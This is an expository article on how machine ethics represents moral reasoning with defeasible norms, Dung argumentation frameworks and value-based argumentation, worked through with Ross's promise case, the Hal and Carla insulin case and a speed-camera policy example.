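# Formal Argumentation and Defeasible Norms for Representing Ethical Reasoning in Machines

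## Why represent ethical reasoning as arguments that can be defeated?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines act in morally acceptable ways. Engineers can train a system on examples of good and bad conduct, or they can write moral rules that a program checks its options against. Fisher, List and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Engineering Moral Machines*, after a 2016 seminar. Training requires no finished moral theory, but a trained system may be unable to explain why the actions it chooses are moral. Written rules allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that the reasoning works as intended. But nobody has completely formalised common-sense morality, whose rules are often vague and can conflict.

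Formal argumentation and defeasible norms are part of the approach of writing ethical rules for machines, and are largely meant to handle conflicts between those rules. Formal argumentation represents the considerations for and against an action as arguments in a graph, and computes which arguments can be accepted together. A defeasible norm is a rule of conduct that holds by default but can be overridden by new information.

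### A promise and an accident

In *The Right and the Good*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) describes an everyday version of the problem. He imagines that he has promised to meet a friend at a particular time for some trivial purpose, but that by breaking the promise he could prevent a serious accident or help its victims. He thinks he should break it, and few readers would disagree.

Suppose a programmer writes the two duties as strict rules. If you have promised to do something, you ought to do it. If you can relieve someone's serious distress, you ought to relieve it. Both conditions hold, so you ought to be at the café at six and you ought to be at the roadside at six. Now add two principles that seem harmless. If you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both, and if you ought to do something, you can do it. The rules now contradict the fact that nobody can be in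 two places at once. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could derive a duty to do anything, including a duty to drive away.

The programmer could make one of the rules absolute. Ross attributes a view of this kind to Kant, for whom the duty to keep promises has no exception for relieving distress. This removes the contradiction but gives the wrong answer, which is to keep the appointment and leave the victims. Making the duty to relieve distress absolute instead is not much better, because someone is always in distress somewhere, so nobody would ever keep an appointment.

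A single rule, to do whatever produces the most good, could instead replace both. Ross objects with an example in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good for him, and some other act would produce 1,001 units for a person to whom you have promised nothing. The single rule requires you to break the promise for one extra unit, but Ross thinks only a much greater disparity would justify breaking it. This is an appeal to intuition, and he admits that he cannot prove to a doubter that promises create moral claims. But anyone who shares the intuition needs at least two duties, which can again conflict.

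The remaining option is to write the exceptions into the rule: keep promises unless there is a serious accident, the other person has released you, the promise was to commit a crime, and so on. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, objects that envisaging every exception is as impossible as foreseeing every consequence of an action. Legislators avoid this problem by using vague phrases such as "reasonable cause", which leave the particular case to a court. A strict rule with a long list of exceptions also yields no duty until someone has established that none of the exceptions applies, but people who have promised to meet a friend don't check for every possible accident before setting out.

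With a defeasible rule, a program concludes by default that the duty to go holds, and withdraws that conclusion if it finds a reason against it. Classical logic does not allow this, because adding premises never removes a conclusion that already followed. Logicians therefore call reasoning with defaults nonmonotonic.

### Reasons that can be outweighed

Ross's own account of the case supplied the philosophical model. He says that he has two duties, and that in the circumstances one is more of a duty than the other. He calls each a "prima facie duty", meaning a feature that an act has because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and that would make the act a duty proper if it were not also of another morally significant kind. He apologises for the phrase because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be illusory, whereas he means something really present in the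 situation. He compares these duties to forces. Gravity gives a body a tendency to move in one direction, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it.

Ross lists duties of fidelity (which covers promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, without claiming that the list is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls the prima facie duty the most innovative element of his theory.

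Ross holds that a duty still matters when a stronger one overrides it. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend in order to help the injured should feel compunction, he says, and owes it to the friend to make up for it somehow. If the friend had released them from the promise, they would have nothing to make up for. "Defeasible" covers both reasons overridden by stronger ones and reasons cancelled by new information, and a program that outputs only the winning duty doesn't show which of these happened to the other duty.

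Ross is much less helpful on how to decide which duty prevails. He holds that the general duties are self-evident, but that judgements about what to do in a particular case are never certain and cannot be deduced from any principle. He compares them to judgements about the beauty of a poem, which nobody infers from a list of the poem's merits and faults. He answers the complaint that this leaves people without guidance by saying that his rivals must also rely on opinion when they compare, for instance, a quantity of knowledge with a quantity of pleasure. That may be a fair reply to a philosopher, but a programmer still needs a procedure for judging particular cases, and Ross thinks there is none.

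The simplest substitute is a fixed ranking of principles. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that uses a version of Ross's theory. Its designers give the software an "ethical policy", a complete ordering of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and the software picks the action that is least unethical by that ordering. This keeps Ross's plurality of duties but leaves out the judgement he relied on to weigh them in each case. In his view, promise-keeping normally comes before benevolence, and gives way only when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. A fixed ordering of the two principles cannot express this exception unless someone first splits each principle into narrower cases.

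### Whether the designer or the machine does the weighing

A designer could do all the weighing in advance and build in only the result. The philosopher James Moor drew the distinction that most of this literature uses. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) begins with machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right amount without any representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about various situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, it acts from ethics, not merely according to it. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have features like consciousness and free will. Moor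 recommends the explicit agent as the target for research because it is interesting enough to be worth building and researchers can pursue it without settling whether a machine could be conscious.

The line between implicit and explicit agents is less settled than the frequent citations suggest. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object that Moor's version requires examining the machine's internal logic, which in complex systems may be too opaque to be useful to a regulator. They prefer an external test, under which an agent is explicitly ethical in a given choice if the best predictive theory of its behaviour identifies some of the options as the ethical ones, and if nobody can guarantee that it will always take one of those.

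The second condition is awkward for symbolic methods. If engineers prove that a program always complies with its norms, it counts as an implicit agent, however many considerations it weighs. Yet Fisher and colleagues see the possibility of such proofs as one of the main advantages of symbolic reasoning. This probably matters only in closed settings, since Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think such guarantees are unattainable in an open environment. Moor's criterion seems more natural for programs whose moral considerations are written out for anyone to read.

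Different moral theories can recommend the same act for different reasons, so a machine might always do the right thing without representing any reason for it. In his 2019 paper, Bench-Capon expects his agents "merely to behave ethically" and assigns the ethical reasoning to their designer. He had been more ambitious in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (2017), where he and Modgil argued that agents should be able to reason about norms. *When and How to Violate Norms*, also by Bench-Capon and Modgil, explains that agents need this ability because, in situations nobody expected, they must be able to break a norm when that is appropriate. For example, an autonomous car might cross a solid line to avoid a crash.

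Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) also claim to represent ethical reasoning, using conditional norms. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, they describe an advisory component that holds the norms of several parties, such as the user and the manufacturer, and recommends an action to the machine.

Most of this work claims to build machines that reason ethically. Bench-Capon's later paper is a notable exception, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. In his agents, as in Jiminy, people supply the values or norms, and the program works out what follows from them in a given situation. Whether this counts as ethical reasoning depends on how much of the reasoning one thinks people did when they chose those values or norms.

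### Dung's argumentation frameworks

The standard method for working out which considerations survive comes from a paper that was not specifically about ethics. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) set out to formalise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". He defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. The arguments have no inner structure, so the framework can be drawn as dots joined by arrows, and the arrows alone determine which arguments survive.

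A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its own members is admissible, which is the least that one could ask of a position in a debate. Dung then defines several kinds of extension, that is, of sets that a reasoner can accept as a whole:

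- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is as large as possible, in the sense that adding any further arguments would make it inadmissible.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.
- The grounded extension is what results from starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding whatever those defend, and repeating until there is nothing more to add. (For infinite frameworks the exact definition is the least fixed point of the function F, where F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends.)

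Three arguments about the appointment form a chain. Argument A is that you promised to meet your friend at six, so you ought to go. Argument B attacks A on the ground that she sent a message calling the meeting off, so the promise no longer binds you. Argument C attacks B on the ground that her message was about last week's meeting.

Nothing attacks C, so the first step gives F(∅) = {C}. C attacks B, which is the only attacker of A, so C defends A and the second step gives F({C}) = {A, C}. A third step adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C}, and you ought to go. The other definitions give the same result. The admissible sets are ∅, {C} and {A, C}, because A does not attack B and B does not attack C. The largest of them, {A, C}, is the only preferred extension, and it is also stable because it attacks B, the only argument outside it. If C is removed, the extension becomes {B}, and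 if C is put back, A is accepted again. Strict rules could not withdraw and restore conclusions in this way.

The definitions do not always agree. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, though either may be empty. But a framework may have no stable extension. For example, if its only argument attacks itself, the empty set is its preferred extension but is not stable.

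Dung concedes that nobody can formally prove his theory of argumentation correct. He supports it by showing that several earlier systems of nonmonotonic reasoning are special cases of it, and that it captures known solutions in game theory and to the stable marriage problem. These results are good evidence that the framework is general, but no evidence that a set of moral arguments that meets its formal definition of "acceptable" is morally acceptable, which depends entirely on what someone puts into the graph.

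### Two arguments that attack each other

Ross's case differs from the chain because its two arguments have contradictory conclusions and so attack each other. Let P be the argument that you promised, so you ought to go to the café, and let H be the argument that someone is hurt and you can help, so you ought to stay at the roadside. The set {P} is admissible because P attacks its only attacker, and {H} is admissible for the same reason. Both sets are preferred and stable. The grounded extension is empty because the procedure for building it starts from unattacked arguments, and there are none. Dung uses the same graph for the textbook example of Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker, and so presumably a pacifist, but also a Republican, and so presumably not.

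Further facts can break such a tie. If an ambulance crew has already taken over, a third argument attacks H, nothing attacks that third argument, and P is accepted under every definition. Without an ambulance or any other relevant fact, swapping the labels P and H leaves the graph unchanged, so any rule that uses only the arrows must treat the two arguments alike. It can reject both or offer both as alternatives, but it cannot choose the accident over the coffee.

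Some conclusions hold however the tie is resolved. You will be late home either way, so both P and H attack the argument that nobody at home needs a call, and that argument in turn attacks the argument that you ought to ring. The argument for ringing therefore belongs to both preferred extensions. The grounded extension is still empty, so a program that relied on it would not make the call.

It is acceptable to reach no conclusion on a question of belief, as when a historian declines to say whether Nixon was a pacifist. A choice between actions is harder to avoid, because at six o'clock you will be in one place or the other, and if you stop to think you may fail both people. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that argumentation can leave two or more options equally justified, and point out that voting methods have the same problem. They think easy access to explanations compensates for this,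 which is reasonable for an adviser to a smart speaker but perhaps less so for a car.

Something outside the graph has to break the tie, and there are two main proposals. Value-based argumentation labels each argument with the value it promotes, and an attack fails for any person or group that ranks the target's value above the attacker's. The other proposal, prioritised conditional norms, ranks the rules from which duties follow, so that when an agent cannot satisfy two norms at once, the higher-ranked one prevails. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adopts this second approach for agents that learn by trial and error.

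## How does a value-based argumentation framework reach a verdict?

Value-based argumentation breaks ties like Ross's by recording which value each argument promotes. The argument for going to the café promotes fidelity, and the argument for staying at the roadside promotes the relief of suffering. Someone who ranks relief above fidelity can let the argument for staying prevail without finding any mistake in the argument for going.

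The idea comes from Chaim Perelman, a philosopher of law, who held that people can disagree about a decision without either side having made an error of logic, and that whether an argument persuades depends on its audience. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) give the example of income tax in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*. One side wants a higher rate to reduce inequality, and the other wants a lower rate to promote enterprise. Each can agree that the other's policy would work and that its aim is good, and still vote against it. They may simply want different things, whereas in a dispute about a fact at least one side is wrong.

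### Arguments, values and audiences

In 2003 Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, defined a value-based argumentation framework (VAF) as a list of five items, ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩:

- AR is a finite set of arguments.
- *attacks* records which argument attacks which, as in Dung's frameworks, except that no argument may attack itself.
- V is a non-empty set of values, such as life and property.
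- *val* is a function that gives each argument exactly one value from V, the value that accepting the argument would promote or defend.
- P is the set of audiences. Each audience is an ordering of the values, so there can be as many audiences as there are ways of ordering V.

The audience affects only which attacks succeed. Argument X defeats argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank Y's value above X's. An attack therefore succeeds even when both arguments promote the same value or the audience has no preference between their values.

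A value-based framework determines what an audience accepts by deleting every attack that fails for that audience and applying Dung's definitions to what is left. Bench-Capon uses preferred extensions, which are the largest admissible sets. "Preferred" does not refer to preferences between values. Since failed attacks are deleted, an audience can accept an argument together with one that attacks it. Bench-Capon and Atkinson think people often talk this way, as when someone decides to go to Paris by train because it is pleasanter, even though flying is quicker.

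### Hal and Carla

Bench-Capon's main example is a case that the legal theorists Jules Coleman and George Christie had discussed. Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin in an accident he did not cause. He is about to fall into a coma when he reaches Carla's house. Carla is also diabetic, but she is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation?

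| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Hal is justified, because people may use someone else's property to save their own life | life | nothing |
| B: It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights | property | A |
| C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | property | B |
| D: Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty | life | C |

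The first three arguments represent Coleman's position, and Christie adds argument D. Christie also thinks that if Hal would owe nothing when poor, he should owe nothing when he can afford to pay.

Suppose that the audience ranks life above property. D's attack on C succeeds because life outranks property, and C's attack on B succeeds because both arguments promote property. B's attack on A fails, so we delete it. Nothing now defeats A or D, so the audience accepts both. D defeats C, the only attacker of B, so the audience accepts B too. The accepted set is {A, B, D}, which means that Hal was justified and need not pay, although it is still wrong to infringe property rights. Ross would probably have found this odd, since he thought that overriding a duty leaves you with something to make up for.

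Now suppose that the audience ranks property above life. D's attack on C fails, and the other two attacks succeed. Nothing defeats C or D, so the audience accepts both. C defeats B, the only argument that attacks A, so the audience also accepts A. The accepted set is {A, C, D}, which means that Hal was justified but must compensate Carla.

### Arguments that every audience accepts

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it belongs to every preferred extension of every audience, and subjectively acceptable if it belongs to some preferred extension of some audience. In practice, he and his co-authors mostly use "subjectively acceptable" for arguments that some audiences accept and others reject. An argument that no audience accepts is indefensible.

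In the insulin case, A and D are objectively acceptable, while B and C are only subjectively acceptable. Every audience accepts D because nothing attacks it, but audiences accept A for different reasons. If an audience ranks life above property, B's attack on A fails. If it ranks property above life, B's attack would succeed, but C defeats B. People who rank the two values differently can therefore agree that Hal was justified. In Dung's framework, which doesn't use values, all three attacks succeed, which gives {B, D} and rejects A.

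Bench-Capon and Dunne, in *Value Based Argumentation Frameworks*, connect objective acceptance with Perelman's idea of a universal audience, made up of everyone who understands the reasons. They also prove that a ring of three arguments with two values always contains an objectively acceptable argument. Suppose L promotes life, M and N promote property, M attacks L, N attacks M, and L attacks N. In Dung's framework, the only admissible set is the empty set. But if life ranks above property, M's attack on L fails and L survives. If property ranks above life, L's attack on N fails, so N defeats M and L still survives.

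Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, point out that Bench-Capon's notion of objective acceptance, which is meant to cover every audience, ignores those for whom two values tie or cannot be compared. In the insulin case, every attack succeeds for someone who thinks life and property equally important. The result is again {B, D}, so this person rejects the argument that counts as objectively accepted.

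The status of an argument also depends on which other arguments are in the framework. Bench-Capon extends the case with three more:

- E, that poverty is no defence for theft, promotes property and attacks D. A attacks E.
- F, that Hal is endangering Carla's life, promotes life and attacks A. C attacks F, on the ground that proper compensation removes the danger.
- G, that Carla has plenty of insulin, is a statement of fact and attacks F.

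He treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, because letting a preference for life or property override a fact would be wishful thinking. Applying the defeat rule at each stage gives these accepted sets:

| Arguments in the framework | Life first | Property first |
|---|---|---|
| A to D | A, B, D | A, C, D |
| A to F | B, D, E, F | A, C, E |
| A to G | A, B, D, G | A, C, E, G |

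The middle row is strange because, once Carla's life may be at risk, only people who value property above life think Hal was justified in saving his own life. They think so because they accept C, which defeats both arguments against him. People who put life first reject C, which leaves F undefeated. Adding G makes A objectively acceptable again.

Bench-Capon's earlier paper, *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), models the same story with the same two values but somewhat different arguments. In that version, a demand for compensation and the argument that Hal endangers Carla both attack the claim that he is justified. Neither audience accepts the claim, and both conclude that he may take the insulin only if he replaces it before Carla needs it. Both papers consider both orderings of the values, so the change in A's status from indefensible to objectively acceptable comes from how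 Bench-Capon wrote down the arguments and attacks in each paper. "Objective" here means independent of how people rank the values, and two modellers could still disagree about what is objectively acceptable.

### Why each audience gets a single answer

Dung's frameworks can have several preferred extensions, or only an empty one. Bench-Capon proves that a VAF gives each audience exactly one preferred extension, and that it is not empty, as long as the framework has no cycle of attacks among arguments that share the same value.

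When an audience ranks every value above or below every other, an attack fails if the target's value ranks higher than the attacker's. Along a series of successful attacks, the value can therefore stay the same or go down, but it cannot go up. If the series leads back to the argument where it started, the value cannot have gone down either, because it would have had to go up again. All the arguments in a cycle of successful attacks must therefore share one value. If the framework has no cycles whose arguments all share one value, no cycle remains once the failed attacks are removed.

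A finite graph without cycles must contain at least one argument that nothing defeats. If every argument were defeated, tracing the defeats backwards would eventually lead to an argument already visited, which would make a cycle. The procedure for building the grounded extension can therefore start with the undefeated arguments and continue until it has accepted or rejected every argument, because whatever remains at each stage is also a finite graph without cycles. No step involves a choice, so the procedure produces only one set, which is also the only preferred extension.

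Modgil and Bench-Capon make the ranking condition explicit in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*. If you have no view on whether relief outranks fidelity, Ross's two arguments defeat each other, which again leaves two preferred extensions.

The condition about cycles seems harder to accept. Bench-Capon thinks that a cycle within one value is a sure sign of flawed reasoning, and that people should resolve such dilemmas before they argue about what to do. But if two people are bleeding at opposite ends of a road and you can reach only one of them, the arguments for going to each promote life and attack each other, and it isn't obvious what mistake you have made. A VAF gives every audience the same two alternatives, and reranking the values won't decide between them.

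Bench-Capon does allow these cycles for uncertain facts. If nobody knows how much insulin Carla has, we can add an argument H that she does not have enough. G and H attack each other, and both have the value "fact", so each audience now has two preferred extensions. If life comes first and H is true, the accepted set is {B, D, E, F, H}. (Bench-Capon's list omits E, apparently by mistake, since E's only attacker, A, has been defeated.) A sceptic who ranks life first can now reject A by choosing to believe H. Bench-Capon advises settling the facts before trying to persuade anyone about values, which is sensible but not always possible.

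### Arguments that promote several values

Many arguments, including C, serve more than one value, although Bench-Capon labels C only with property. C answers B because compensation respects Carla's rights, and it answers F because compensation keeps her alive.

Kaci and van der Torre allow for this by reversing the function that assigns each argument a value. Their function assigns each value the set of arguments that promote it, so an argument may appear in several sets or in none. The original defeat rule then no longer works. If X promotes life, and Y, which attacks X, promotes both life and property, it is unclear which of Y's values to compare with X's. Kaci and van der Torre regard simple fixes, such as using the most important value an argument promotes, as ad hoc.

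A value-based argumentation framework first ranks the arguments using people's stated preferences among values, then uses that ranking to determine which attacks succeed. This requires deciding how a preference such as "life is preferred to property" applies to individual arguments. It could mean that every argument from life ranks above every argument from property, the reading Bench-Capon's framework implicitly uses. It could also mean that at least one argument from life ranks above all those from property, or that each argument from life ranks above at least one from property.

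Many rankings usually satisfy such statements, so Kaci and van der Torre need a default for choosing one. The optimistic default places each argument as high as the statements allow, and the pessimistic default places it as low as possible. In one of their examples, X, Y and Z each promote a different value, Y and Z attack each other, and the only stated preference is for X's value over Y's. Under the optimistic default, Z joins X at the top and defeats Y, so the grounded extension is {X, Z}. Under the pessimistic default, Z joins Y at the bottom and they defeat each other, so the grounded extension is {X}. The choice of default therefore determines whether Z is accepted, even though no stated preference involves Z's value.

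A defender of the original framework could reply that an argument with two values is really two arguments. Bench-Capon and Atkinson write their own examples this way. For the trip to Paris, one argument is that Katie should take the train for comfort, and another is that she and her colleague should both take it because travelling alone is boring. This keeps the defeat rule simple. But each argument is then weighed against its attackers separately, so comfort and avoiding boredom together never count for more than either would alone.

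### Many lesser values against a greater one

If ten arguments from property attack a single argument from life, all ten attacks fail for anyone who ranks life first, and a hundred would fail too. Bench-Capon and Atkinson say that values are goods desirable in themselves, not numerical measures of an argument's strength, so on their view there are no quantities to add up.

The framework records which value an argument promotes, but not how much of that value is at stake. An argument therefore can't be defeated by one that promotes a lower-ranked value, however little the first has at stake. Some people will think this is right when life is ranked above property. It is less plausible when safety is ranked above speed, because hardly anyone who puts safety first would drive at walking pace to remove a tiny risk. For the same reason, the framework can't directly express Ross's rule that a trivial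 promise gives way to a very great good. Modgil and Bench-Capon suggest that future versions could record degrees, so that an argument could withstand an attack from another argument promoting the same value if it promoted that value to a greater extent.

Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, instead ranks whole situations. He starts from a finite list of "cases", which are consistent, mutually exclusive descriptions, and ranks them, allowing ties. An argument from a premise to a conclusion is presumptively valid if some case in which both hold ranks at least as high as every case in which the premise holds. His driving example has three cases: driving for maximum speed at the expense of safety, driving for maximum safety at the expense of speed, and not driving. If the fast case ranks above the safe one, "you are driving" presumptively supports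 maximising speed but not maximising safety. If the two tie, it supports each separately but not both together, because no case contains both.

Ranking situations allows combinations of considerations to be taken into account. Someone who generally puts safety above speed can still rank a slightly less safe case with several other advantages above a perfectly safe case without them. The drawback is that ten considerations, each present or absent, give 1,024 possible combinations to rank, while a VAF would need only an ordering of ten values.

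Numbers might reduce the work of ordering cases. Verheij draws on his earlier research on evidence, which connected rankings with numerical measures such as probabilities, but his ethical examples use only rankings and contain no rule for adding up values. A designer could supply such a rule by giving each value a weight, scoring each case by the sum of the weights, and applying Verheij's definitions to the resulting order. Because the definitions use only the order, the designer would have to defend the weights on other grounds.

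### Arguing about the ranking

A VAF takes each audience's ordering of values as given. Modgil and Bench-Capon cite the philosopher John Searle's objection that people more often form their preferences by reasoning about what to do than start out with them. Hal, for example, might have had no opinion about life and property until he had to decide what to do in Carla's kitchen.

They turn rankings into arguments. "Life outranks property" becomes an argument that attacks B's attack on A, while "property outranks life" attacks D's attack on C. The two ranking arguments also attack each other. Arguments on a further level stand for whole audiences, and each blocks the attacks on the ranking arguments its audience favours. People can also add their own reasons, for example by attacking "property outranks life" on the ground that Carla can replace her insulin but Hal cannot replace his life.

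Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that a layered framework of this kind can be rewritten as an ordinary Dung framework without changing which of the original arguments are justified. The rewriting adds arguments such as "B defeats A", which other arguments can attack. If the framework includes all possible audiences, the objectively acceptable arguments are those in every preferred extension, and the subjectively acceptable ones are those in at least one.

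They also use the rewritten framework to improve a debating game. In earlier versions, a player who defended an objectively acceptable argument had to commit to a ranking, even though the argument survives under any ranking. In the ring of L, M and N, the defender of L now answers M's attack by claiming that life outranks property, and the opponent can reply only that property outranks life. The defender then withdraws the claim and uses N to defeat M. The opponent can't answer that L defeats N, because it doesn't under the ranking the opponent has just committed to, so the defender wins without being committed to a ranking.

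This makes the ranking open to argument but does not guarantee that the argument will end. If each side just asserts its own ranking, every audience keeps its own preferred extension. Choosing between audiences then requires further arguments at a higher level, which can also meet with objections.

### When two audiences disagree

For the original four arguments, both audiences accept that Hal was justified, but they disagree about whether he has to pay. The framework has no rule for choosing between {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}. Bench-Capon's aim was to explain how people can disagree rationally, so he does not regard this as a defect.

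With more than two values, people can sometimes accept the same argument even if they disagree about most of the ranking. Bench-Capon's 2002 paper describes a ring of seven arguments with three values in which one argument is accepted under five of the six possible orderings of the values.

Where this doesn't happen, Bench-Capon and Atkinson suggest finding new arguments that appeal to each audience's existing values, or persuading one side to change its ranking. They cite the British Conservatives' case for cutting income tax on high earners in the 1980s. At party conferences, the Conservatives argued that people deserve to keep more of what they earn. Most voters did not pay the higher rates, so the party told them that the benefits would trickle down to everyone. Bench-Capon and Atkinson take Margaret Thatcher's two re-elections as a sign that this worked, but election results are rather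 weak evidence for the effect of a single argument.

The kind of conversation also affects whose ranking of values counts. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* distinguishes persuasion from deliberation. In persuasion the listener's ranking decides, because people accept only what is acceptable on their own values. In deliberation neither side can impose its ranking, and part of the task is to find one that everyone can accept. A machine that had to advise Hal on whether to leave money on Carla's table would need someone to tell it which audience's ranking to use.

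## How are arguments about what to do generated?

In the insulin case, Bench-Capon wrote the arguments and attacks by hand and chose a value for each argument. Atkinson and Bench-Capon derive arguments more systematically from a description of the situation, using this template: in circumstances R, we should do action A, which will bring about circumstances S, achieving goal G and so promoting value V.

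For example, many British motorists speed and too many people die on the roads (R). The government should install speed cameras (A), so that motorists slow down and fewer people die (S). The government wants fewer deaths (G) because it values life (V).

The template comes from the practical syllogism in philosophy. In Anthony Kenny's example, I have to be in London at 4.15, the 2.30 train will get me there, so I'll catch the 2.30. Both premises can be true and I may still sensibly do something else, because there is an earlier train or because I would rather not go to London. In *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney therefore treat such an argument as a presumptive justification, which stands until somebody raises an objection that its defender can't answer. They build on the work of Douglas Walton, who attached standard "critical questions"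 to common forms of argument. Walton's version goes from a goal to an action without mentioning values, so it gives no reason to prefer one of two actions that achieve the same goal.

### Seventeen ways to object

Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen critical questions, and an unfavourable answer to any of them is a counter-argument.

Three questions concern the facts: whether the circumstances are as described, whether they are possible, and whether the action is possible. An opponent of speed cameras might reply that most drivers already obey the limit, or that nobody could install cameras on the proposed scale.

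Six of the questions concern the effects of acting. Will the action have the stated consequences, will those achieve the goal, and will the goal promote the value? Are the consequences and the goal possible? Could other people's actions lead to a different outcome? For example, the opponent might argue that drivers will ignore the cameras, or that they will slow down but just as many people will die.

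The other eight questions concern the choice between values. Is there another way to bring about the same consequences, achieve the same goal or promote the same value? Does the action have a side effect that demotes this value, or a different one? Does it promote some other value, or rule out another action that would? Is the value legitimate? The opponent might propose educating drivers instead, or object that cameras intrude on privacy. Objecting that an action promotes an additional value can be a way to challenge someone's motives, as when people suspect that the cameras are really there to make money.

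In a value-based framework, an established fact defeats an argument whatever value the argument promotes, but a privacy objection that appeals to freedom fails against an argument that promotes life if the audience ranks life above freedom.

### A map of states and joint actions

A program needs a formal description of the situation before it can fill in the template. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an action-based alternating transition system with values (AATS+V), a map of the states that the world can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. Wooldridge and van der Hoek devised the version without values. For n agents, the full definition is a list of n + 9 items, ⟨Q, q₀, Ag, Ac₁, …, Acₙ, ρ, τ, Φ, π, V, δ⟩:

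- Q is a finite, non-empty set of states, and q₀ is the initial state.
- Ag is the set of agents, and Acᵢ is the set of actions available to agent i. No action belongs to two agents, so the ant's working and the grasshopper's working count as different actions.
- ρ gives, for each action, the states in which an agent can perform it.
- τ takes a state and a joint action, which consists of one action by each agent, and gives the state that results. It is a partial function, because some joint actions are impossible in some states.
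- Φ is a set of basic propositions, and π gives the ones that are true in each state.
- V is a set of values. For each value, δ labels the move from one state to another with + if the move promotes the value, − if it demotes it and = if it does neither.

In a joint action, agents act at the same time but do not necessarily cooperate. Each agent controls only its own part of the action, so it may not know which state will result.

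The program can construct an argument for agent i to do α in state q if it finds a joint action j that includes α and leads to a state q′ = τ(q, j), where at least one proposition changes its truth value between q and q′, and δ(q, q′, v) = + for some value v. It can find many of the objections in the same way. The move to q′ has a harmful side effect if δ(q, q′, w) = − for some other value w. Other agents can prevent the move to q′ if another joint action j′ also includes α but τ(q, j′) ≠ τ(q, j).

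Some of the questions can't produce an objection like this. If the program took an argument from its own map, then on that map the action has the stated effect and the effect promotes the value, so only someone with a different map can dispute either.

A less obvious limitation of the definition is that δ depends only on the states before and after an action, not on the action itself. Atkinson and Bench-Capon want to allow for actions that are good or bad in themselves. But if the states record only who has food, stealing food gets the same labels as receiving it as a gift. The designer can avoid this by adding a proposition to the state, such as "the food is stolen".

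### From the map to a choice

In *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments About Action*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon divide practical reasoning into three stages. The agent represents the situation as an AATS, resolves its uncertainties about which state it is in, and then argues about which action to take.

In the speed camera example, the government can install cameras, educate motorists or do nothing. Motorists can slow down or keep speeding. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add "nature" as a third agent, whose action determines whether deaths fall. Besides doing nothing, this gives five joint actions:

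| Government | Motorists | Deaths | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cameras | keep speeding | no change | budget | freedom |
| cameras | slow down | fall | life, compliance | freedom |
| cameras | slow down | no change | compliance | freedom |
| education | slow down | fall | life, compliance | budget |
| education | keep speeding | fall | life | budget |

(In the last row, motorists still speed but have become better drivers.)

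The table yields five arguments for acting. Cameras could promote life, the budget or compliance with the law, and education could promote life or compliance. The table also yields two arguments against, since cameras reduce freedom and education costs money.

The next stage is to settle the facts. Suppose that cameras will make motorists slow down, and that slower driving will reduce deaths. This answers the factual objections to the argument that cameras save lives. It also defeats the argument that cameras help the budget, which depends on people continuing to speed.

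The remaining arguments and attacks form a VAF, and the choice depends on the ranking of the values:

| Ranking, highest first | Accepted action |
|---|---|
| budget, life, freedom, compliance | cameras, to save lives |
| budget, freedom, life, compliance | nothing |
| freedom, life, budget, compliance | education, to save lives |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon also think the government would choose education if it ranked freedom first, then budget, life and compliance. This seems to be a slip, because the objection about cost would defeat the argument for education under that ranking. They are right that the first ranking still favours cameras if motorists keep speeding, though the accepted argument is then that cameras help the budget.

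If life ranks above both freedom and budget, the arguments for cameras and for education both survive the objections. They attack each other because they are alternatives, and they promote the same value, so the audience has two preferred extensions. Bench-Capon's proof that each audience gets a single answer assumes there are no cycles of arguments that promote the same value, but the critical questions produce such a cycle whenever two alternative actions promote the same value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would choose education because it avoids overriding the objection about privacy. But cameras would avoid overriding the objection about cost, so their reason favors education only for someone who cares more about privacy than money.

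### Work or play in summer

Bench-Capon applies the method to Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each of them can work or play. Work is unpleasant but produces more food than the worker needs, and play is pleasant but produces none. In winter, anyone who played has to ask for food. A worker can give away the surplus or enjoy it at a feast. If everybody played, they all die because nobody has food. In the fable, the ant works, the grasshopper plays, and the ant refuses to feed her. Bench-Capon uses the same map for the parable of the Prodigal Son, in which the father works, the son plays, and the father feeds him.

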